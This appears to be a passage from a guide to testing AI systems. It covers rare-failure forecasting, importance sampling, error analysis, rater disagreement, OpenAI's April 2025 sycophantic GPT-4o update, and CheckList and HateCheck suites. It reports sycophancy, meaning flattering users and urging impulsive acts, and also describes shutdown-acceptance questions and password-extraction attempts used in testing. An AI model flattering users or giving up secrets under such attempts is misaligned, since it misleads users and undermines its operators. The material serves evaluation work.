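3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all inputs that would score at least as high, and fit a straight line log S = aψ + b by least squares.
4. For a deployment of n inputs, set S = 1/n and extend the line to get ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

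The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the shop's line gives p = 0.1% for the worst message in 100 and p = 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two further drops of one third give 3.1 at 10,000 messages and 2.0 at 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The shop should expect the next 100,000 messages to include one on which the assistant fails about one time in eight, although no message it has tested had a failure rate close to that.

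We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which log S is nearly a straight line at high scores.

The method was tested mainly on requests for dangerous information, where the probability of a particular forbidden answer could be computed. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, it forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

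The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a deployment of 10,000 requests, increasing the test sample from 100 to 1,000 requests reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude.

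The forecasts were better for a less extreme quantity. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a temporary shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any of the instructions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, but it rose to 0.19 on questions where no set of instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

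Elicitation probabilities also give a more general version of the detection formula. If n inputs have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be close to 1 even when every pᵢ is small. Fixing only the worst input may therefore leave most of the risk.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method assumes both that the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment and that the test sample includes the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment.

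The forecasts were tested on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The risk measured was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. Each forecast used a sample of 44 prompts to predict the highest probability in a larger set, and each setting was repeated 200 times. For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low for some sizes of the larger set. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among the Gemma 3 models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next size up and 246 for the largest.

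These results cover one kind of risk, with each model judged at its own worst size, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues used. But larger samples didn't eliminate the error. In a related test on one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the sample. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts in the sample, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

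Part of the error is noise from fitting a line to only ten points, which on average makes the forecast too high. This is consistent with the original forecasts being too low only 34% of the time. The shape of the tail can also make the forecast too low, if the highest scores rise faster than the line, or too high, if they level off near a ceiling. Adding a standard safety margin can't fix this, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and the risk.

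Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. An earlier version also improved the forecasts, but when they looked at the models' replies to ordinary prompts, they found that most consisted of asterisks, so they don't count those runs as evidence for the method.

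### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure's probability from a modified model that fails more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x, and q(x) the probability that the modified model gives it. The tester samples k outputs from the modified model and computes

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average the modified model produces output x in a share q(x) of the samples, and the weight p(x)/q(x) turns that share back into p(x). The estimate is therefore correct on average for the original model.

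Suppose a customer insists on a wrong delivery date, and the assistant agrees to please them in 1 run out of 10,000. A test of 500 ordinary runs has a 95% chance of missing this failure. If a modified assistant agrees in 1 run out of 10, 500 runs produce about 50 failures. If each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely from the original assistant, each gets a weight of 1/1,000, and the original assistant's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

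Angell and colleagues build the modified model by steering. They measure the difference in the model's internal activity between replies that show a trait and replies that don't, then add that difference to the model's activity as it generates text. Steering harder produces more failures, but it also makes the outputs less like the original model's, so a few outputs get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. To limit this, they can blend in the original model's word probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words.

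They tested the method on harmful answers, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs, and they report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. For sycophancy and made-up facts, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for rarer failures.

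The comparison is least convincing for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary outputs per request, and a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. Angell and colleagues left out the requests where that happened. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a shop that rents its model from a supplier usually can't use it.

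Importance sampling can lose this advantage when events are even rarer. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how often a random input makes a small model choose one particular next word, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Here importance sampling has to search for unusual inputs instead of unusual outputs. For the rarest words, it often finds none and estimates their probability as zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model never chooses them.

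Parulekar and Liu instead adapt multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through five levels, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and no single step requires a huge sample. They search for such cases in the model's internal activity instead of in text. Their method often beat the best earlier one when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A shop deciding whether to release an assistant would probably also prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

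### Inputs missing from the sample

In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that makes a model very likely to fail. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. They consider fitting the line to more scores, estimating the rarity of each score differently, and replacing the line with another curve. None of these helps, because the scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the missing kind. Importance sampling has the same limitation, since it makes failures more common only on the inputs the tester already has.

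A large enough random sample of deployment prompts would eventually include the rare ones, but a sample from a different source may never include them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a model instructed to keep a password secret. They made forecasts from the mildest type of attempt to extract it, which never had more than a 0.7% chance of working, and checked them against other types. For 25 of the 40 passwords, some of the other attempts worked more than half the time. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 tests, and the average squared error was more than four times as large as when the sample and the deployment contained the same mix of attempts.

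They also prove that test inputs can be almost identical to deployment inputs by common statistical measures of overall difference and still have a very different worst case.

The same applies to the shop's spring messages. After handling 3,000 of them without a failure, the assistant might still get every complaint about a late Christmas present wrong. Replaying last December's conversations would test those complaints, but someone has to think of a kind of message that no customer has sent yet before it can be tested.

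## What does reading outputs find, and what does it miss?

Reading conversations the assistant has already had is the easiest way to learn about failures nobody has thought of. But readers miss things, and two people who read the same conversation often judge it differently.

### How to find faults by reading

Practitioners call the systematic version of this *error analysis*. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt it from qualitative research:

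1. Collect about 100 records of real conversations that cover different customers and kinds of request. Each record should include everything the assistant did, such as looking up an order, as well as its replies. A team without users can invent the customers' messages.
2. Have someone who knows the business read each record and write free notes on whatever went wrong. If several things did, it is usually enough to note the earliest, because it may have caused the others.
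3. Group similar notes into kinds of fault.
4. Count the conversations in each group.
5. Keep reading until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of fault or changing the definitions of existing ones. Researchers call this point *saturation*.

The reader should note any problem that a customer would care about, whether or not the model caused it. In an example from *AI Evals*, an assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. The assistant may have no way to look up the link, but the customer still needs it. The reader can get through more conversations if the team waits to work out causes until it has decided which faults to fix.

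A language model can help group the notes and search for similar cases. Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least 30 conversations first, because early suggestions from a model can bias the reader. They also want a person to check the groups. For example, if customers keep complaining about "lag", a model might file the complaints under general performance problems, and the team would overlook the slow replies.

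Suppose the shop's 100 conversations contain 11 missing tracking links, four requests for an order number the customer had already given, and two cancellations of the wrong order. The shop can probably fix the links by giving the assistant access to them. The wrong cancellations are rarer but do more harm, so they deserve a test. The shop shouldn't conclude that 2% of all its conversations end in a wrong cancellation, because it chose these 100 for variety rather than at random.

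The figure of 100 is only a convention. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), Strick van Linschoten's notes on Husain and Shankar's course, calls it "just a magic number" and says that reading that many takes about an hour. Saturation doesn't guarantee a complete list of faults. If 30 random conversations in a row reveal nothing new, up to 10% of conversations could still contain a fault that nobody has noted, by the rule of three.

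Husain and Shankar recommend spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, which is enough to show common faults but few rare ones. They want teams to read outputs before writing tests, partly because failures are hard to anticipate. Some faults disappear once teams tell the model about a preference they had never written down, such as keeping replies short, so testing for those would be wasted effort. Husain and Shankar also argue that people can't fully describe what they want from a system until they have seen what it does.

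### Standards change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for the way people revise their standards while grading. They gave nine practitioners who had built products with language models up to 40 minutes each to write automatic checks for one task while thinking aloud. For that task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, had them mark outputs as good or bad, and then selected the checks that best matched their marks.

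Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another had to reconsider whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Most had chosen criteria before grading anything, and some of them regretted it. Grading first helped, but the criteria could still change afterwards.

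Nine people is a small sample, and most of them were working on a task the researchers had supplied, so they had less reason to hold firm views about it beforehand. They also had little time to revise their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled those criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs.

This adaptation can be a problem, because someone who changes "all" to "most" may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may just have got used to the model's mistakes. The shop could justify the same change for cancellation notices by arguing that most of them are accurate. It should have a better reason for relaxing a rule about a serious fault than how often the assistant breaks it.

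Human judgement improved the checks in one of two further experiments. On 100 product descriptions, four checks based on criteria the researchers chose caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On information extracted from 84 medical conversations, the two approaches did equally well. The researchers also graded the outputs, which may have favoured the criteria they chose.

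Standards can also drift over months while the model stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They included only pairs of fixed model versions. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. It rose at a similar rate among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so voters had become harder to please without changing which models they preferred.

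So if a reviewer fails 5% of the shop's conversations in spring and 7% in autumn, the assistant may be just as good as before. To check, the shop could mix some spring conversations into the autumn batch without telling the reviewer. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a similar method for correcting ratings. Scientists rated research ideas in two rounds, both of which included the same control idea. The researchers then subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the control idea from that scientist's second-round ratings.

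### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a few people who had tried out an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, sensed a problem that the measurements had missed. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

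The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Four kinds of check preceded the release:

| Check | What it involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test datasets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
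| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model, known informally as "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Small A/B tests | A few users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

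None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

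It later called the launch "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

### How far to trust a hunch

In OpenAI's account, the testers felt the model was "slightly off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. An impression like that is difficult to weigh against a favourable A/B test. If the testers had collected 15 conversations in which the model endorsed a bad idea, the problem would have been harder to dismiss, and OpenAI could have written a test for it.

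Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch, the testers had already identified the problem, and the mistake was to release the update anyway.

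One case can't show how often testers' hunches are right. This one became public because the update went badly. If testers had felt equally uneasy about seven other updates that caused no trouble, their hunches would have been right only one time in eight, and outsiders would probably never have heard about the other seven. To measure how often the hunches are right, a company would have to record its testers' impressions before every release and compare them with what happened afterwards. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

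In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica questions whether people's judgements of a model's personality are stable and whether they reveal much about the risk of an update. The A/B test partly supports her doubts, since its users were also reading the model's replies and seemed to like them.

A company can still act on a hunch without basing the whole release decision on it. It could delay the release for a day or two while the uneasy testers read more conversations, write down examples and try to define the fault.

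### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can agree on most outputs just because most outputs are fine. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the share of outputs on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each fail 10 of the shop's 100 conversations, and only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 conversations, which sounds good. But by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so κ is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 15 conversations that at least one reviewer failed, they disagree about ten.

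Expert reviewers can disagree widely about the same outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 model replies about mental health on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The disagreement was systematic because each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy. Averaging their ratings would hide a real dispute about what makes a reply good.

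More specific criteria may help human raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to define what a safe reply to someone with symptoms of psychosis should contain. Human raters using these criteria reached substantial agreement. The researchers list using domain experts as raters among their future improvements, which suggests that these raters were not experts and might have missed a danger that the criteria left out.

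People also agree more readily that an output is wrong than on what is wrong with it. In Beesetty's (2026) *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 model answers to mathematics problems. They agreed almost perfectly with a language model judging the same answers on whether each was correct (κ = 0.93), but barely agreed with it on whether a wrong answer showed one particular fault, noticing a detail and then dropping or misusing it (κ = 0.09). Two people who judged this fault separately reached κ = 0.66, excluding cases the second person found unclear. When the language model received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with a second group of readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so much of the disagreement had come from how the instructions defined the fault.

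Definitions also affect the counts in an error analysis. Half of the 1,546 wrong answers in Beesetty's full set showed signs of more than one kind of fault. The classifier put each answer into the first category that fitted, so the same fault could account for between 26% and 76% of the wrong answers, depending on the order of the categories. The shop would similarly undercount faults that tend to come late if it noted only the earliest fault in each conversation.

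When several people review outputs, Husain and Shankar advise them to judge the same examples separately, discuss their differences, rewrite the rule that caused each one and then relabel the affected examples. For most small and medium-sized companies, they prefer to let one expert make the final decision. This is quicker and gives the team a consistent standard, but it hides disagreement without resolving it. If experts agree as little as the psychiatrists did, the choice of expert could determine which replies pass.

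### Faults that readers miss

Manual review can remove most errors and still leave a substantial number. *For the record*, a review of research on automatically written clinical notes, cites a finding that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes came from speech recognition, so the figures may not apply to a chatbot's replies. The paper also suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A reader at the shop might easily approve a polite, accurate refund message that doesn't mention a £5 return fee.

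Fluent writing can also hide mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models over three rounds of increasingly difficult tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked and accepted some well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. The study is largely qualitative and doesn't establish how often evaluators make these errors.

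A reader who notices a fault only half the time has to read about twice as many outputs to find it. If the fault affects 1 conversation in 1,000, the reader would need about 6,000 conversations, rather than 3,000, for a 95% chance of noticing it, and their attention might not last that long.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the three, long runs became more frequent in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This suggests that they were paying less attention, but labelling sentiment is a different task from looking for faults in a model's outputs.

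In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), four of the seven people who compared stories reported no fatigue, and their pace stayed steady. Only one thought tiredness would have changed their answers, and two said "maybe". Agreement was still low, so rest breaks alone would probably not have made their judgements consistent.

### Expertise, languages and cost

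An outsider without specialist knowledge can find many problems. Husain reports finding chatbots that mishandled several short text messages sent in a row, and others that didn't ask a follow-up question when a request was obviously vague. But judging whether medical or legal advice is sound takes an expert. Husain and Shankar also warn against outsourcing error analysis, because contractors who don't know the product tend to label superficially and the team doesn't learn from the failures.

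The reader also has to know the customer's language. A translation can preserve the literal meaning of a reply but lose its tone, and what counts as polite varies between cultures. Beesetty's comparison with native speakers also led to the discovery that the Bengali and Chinese translations of some test problems had lost an essential clause, so models were marked down for failing to solve incomplete problems.

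Even carefully selected native speakers don't always agree on how certain a statement sounds. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers chose the most accurate applicants in each language to rate the certainty of a model's statements. An individual annotator matched the agreed category 93% of the time in German, 87% in English and 79% in Mandarin. These figures exclude the roughly 5% of statements on which there was no consensus. Certainty may be harder to classify in some languages, so the lower Mandarin figure doesn't show that Mandarin speakers are less careful.

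Expert time is expensive, and reviewing outputs can take a lot of it. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers report that doctors may spend more time editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would have spent writing it themselves. Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation took up 60–80% of development time on their own projects, and that they spent most of that time understanding failures.

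Having several people review each output multiplies the hours of work. For *F-Actor* (2026), 12 computer scientists spent an average of 56 minutes each rating 60 samples of dialogue. Three people rated every sample, so 240 samples took about 11 hours of work. At that rate, the shop would need about 140 hours of work to have three people read each of 3,000 conversations, and would have to repeat it whenever it changed the assistant.

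## How does a property-by-property test suite work, and what has it found?

Once a team has written a test, a program can rerun it after every change to the assistant, which takes far less work than having three people read another 3,000 conversations. But the team still has to decide what to test. CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, helps them choose and then turns each idea into hundreds of test cases.

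### The grid of capabilities and test types

A shop can use CheckList on a model it rents from a supplier as easily as on one it built itself. The tester starts by drawing a grid. Each row is a capability, meaning something a system must be able to do with language. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten:

- vocabulary
- synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typos and irrelevant changes
- names of people and places
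- fairness
- the order of events
- negation
- coreference, such as working out whom "she" refers to
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- logic

Testers then add capabilities that matter for their own task.

Each column is a type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the types with sentiment analysis, in which a system labels a text as positive, negative or neutral.

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known right answers, all aimed at one behaviour. For example, the system should label "This was a good flight" as positive.
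- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. Replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change the sentiment.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. If the tester adds "You are lame" to the tweet, the sentiment shouldn't become more positive.

Part of the grid for Google's sentiment service looked like this, with the share of cases it failed in each cell:

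| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The blank cells are useful too, because they make the tester ask whether a test of that type would make sense.

Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled answers because they compare two outputs. For example, changing "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet shouldn't change its sentiment, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use real, unlabelled airline tweets. The shop could likewise take last month's unlabelled messages, change "kettle" to "toaster" in both the message and the order record, and check that the assistant does the same thing.

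However, these tests check only whether the answers are consistent, so an assistant that passed every message to a member of staff would never fail an invariance test. When a test fails, someone still has to work out which of the two answers was wrong. Small fluctuations can also look like failures, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

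### A negation test from template to failure rate

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment system understands that "I didn't love the food" is negative. CheckList turns this sentence into a test as follows:

1. Replace the parts that can vary with slots, which gives the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}".
2. List words for each slot, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing.
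3. Use a language model to suggest more words. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", one model suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts into positive and negative verbs.
4. Combine every entry with every other. Five negations, ten verbs and ten things give 500 sentences, all of which should come out as negative.
5. Run the system on all of them and divide the number of wrong labels by the number of sentences.

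Google's service failed 76.4% of the cases in the negation test, which would be 382 out of 500. Varying the wording matters because a system may understand "didn't" but not "can't say I". However, 500 sentences from one template are much less informative than 500 unrelated ones. The failure rate applies to this kind of sentence and doesn't show how often the system misreads what customers actually write.

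### What the tests found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained further on film reviews. On the benchmark reviews that contained a negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. The failure rates on CheckList's negation tests were often much higher:

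| Example and right answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (positive or neutral) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (positive or neutral) | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." (negative) | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

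The commercial services failed 90% to 100% of the cases with the negation at the end. Their developers tested them regularly and recommended them for social media, where people often write such sentences.

The evidence against RoBERTa is weaker. It handled most negations at the end of a sentence correctly, and its worst failures were on neutral sentences. Both BERT and RoBERTa were trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative, so neither had learned a neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, but a model trained to choose between two labels will rarely produce a probability in that range. This doesn't explain BERT's 84.8% failure rate, because that test accepted both positive and neutral answers.

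Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to publish tests with high failure rates. The table is good evidence that these faults existed, but it doesn't show what share of all reasonable tests the systems would have failed.

The tests also found differences between models with almost equal benchmark scores. BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3% at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. One test paired a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with a question about their life afterwards. BERT wrongly labelled every pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no mistakes.

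Another model answered questions about short texts. When it read sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and was asked who was a doctor, it wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her 3.2% of the time. The pattern was reversed for secretaries, where it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The average error rate over both versions of the doctor test would be about 46%, which would look like general trouble with negation and hide the gender bias.

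### Did CheckList help people find faults?

A new method that finds faults in research models may add little for a company that already tests its product carefully, so Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team was already using public benchmarks and its own tests of negation and emojis, and it added new examples whenever it fixed a bug.

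The researchers explained the method without showing their own tests. The team proposed about 30 tests, and together they built about 20 of them before time ran out. Some covered things the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou", implicit negation like "I wish it was good", and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as a missing amenity. The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and said it would adopt the method.

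This is encouraging, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many bugs the team found, and no comparison team spent the same five hours using a different method. People who know a product well might find new faults in an afternoon with any reasonable method.

The second study did include a comparison. Eighteen practitioners, eight from industry and ten from academia, spent two hours writing tests for BERT's judgements of duplicate questions. One group of six received no help, another received the list of capabilities, and a third received the list plus the template tools. The averages per person were:

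| | No help | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 out of 5, meaning it was worth investigating and fixing.

Most of the improvement came with the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added only 0.7 serious bugs per person, a difference too small to mean much with six people in each group. Many participants seem to have lacked ideas about what to test. Templates may still have helped, because Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without them sometimes tested the right capability with too few varied examples to expose a fault.

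Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, which could have inflated the counts. But when someone who had written no tests rated the same bugs, the overall results were nearly identical. A more important limitation is that all three groups wrote tests. The study supports giving test writers a list of capabilities, but it can't show whether people find more bugs in two hours of writing tests than in two hours of reading outputs.

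### HateCheck, a suite for one task

A general list of capabilities will miss faults that only people in a particular field know about. To build *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate speech detection systems, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Most interviewees had no technical background. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the researchers wrote tests for this error.

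HateCheck kept 29 of 59 possible tests. It left out anything that people disagree about, such as whether a joke is hateful, because a test case needs a clear right answer. This makes the suite more reliable, but it also removes some of the hardest decisions a moderator faces. The psychiatrists who disagreed about what makes a good reply would also have had trouble agreeing on the right answers for a test suite.

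Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless ones that look similar. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful sentence. Five people labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT trained on different data. Perspective had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.6%, but it was worst on negated hate, which is sentences of the form "No [member of a group] deserves to die". It correctly classified only 3.8% of these as harmless, compared with 12.8% and 12.0% for the BERT models.

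SiftNinja got 96.2% of the same cases right by calling almost everything harmless, and it recognised only 9.0% of the hateful sentences in the suite. A model can therefore pass a test of one property for a bad reason, so the suite also needs a test for the opposite error. If the shop tests that its assistant refuses refunds to people who never bought anything, it should also test that the assistant gives genuine customers their refunds.

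The two BERT models had the same design but different weaknesses. On cases that mentioned women, the first was 34.9% accurate and the second 52.3%. On cases that mentioned disabled people, the first was 71.0% accurate and the second 37.1%. This suggests that the training data was a cause, although a test that uses only inputs and outputs can't prove it.

A suite like this doesn't transfer automatically to a new setting. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages but dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

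### Properties of today's assistants

A classifier chooses from a few labels, whereas an assistant writes free text and takes actions. The three test types still work. The shop might write tests like these:

| Property | Test | The assistant passes if | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Ask for a summary of an order in at most 100 words | The reply has 100 words or fewer | Minimum functionality |
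| Refusal | Ask for another customer's address | The reply doesn't reveal it | Minimum functionality |
| Factual constraint | Ask what it costs to return a kettle | The reply gives the £5 fee in the shop's policy | Minimum functionality |
| Consistency under rewording | Send one cancellation request in ten different wordings | It cancels the same order every time | Invariance |
| Response to a changed fact | Mark the order as shipped and send the request again | It no longer tries to cancel the order | Directional expectation |

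Separate results for each property can change which model a team chooses. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests how models handle conflicting instructions and reports results for six properties. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 had similar averages, 93.1 and 92.7, but Claude scored much higher on disclosure control (96.0 to 68.5) and Grok scored higher on capability authorization (94.2 to 81.6). A shop mainly worried about leaking customers' addresses should care much more about the gap in disclosure control than about the average.

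**Format and rewording.** Format is the easiest property to test because a program can count words or check for a missing heading. IFEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, has 541 prompts with 25 types of requirement. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the prompts. They then used a language model to write nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrased it, three added an unrelated requirement, and three changed the task or a detail of the requirement, for example by asking for a blog post of "around 450" words instead of "at least 400".

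GPT-5 passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of the families. It passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4%.

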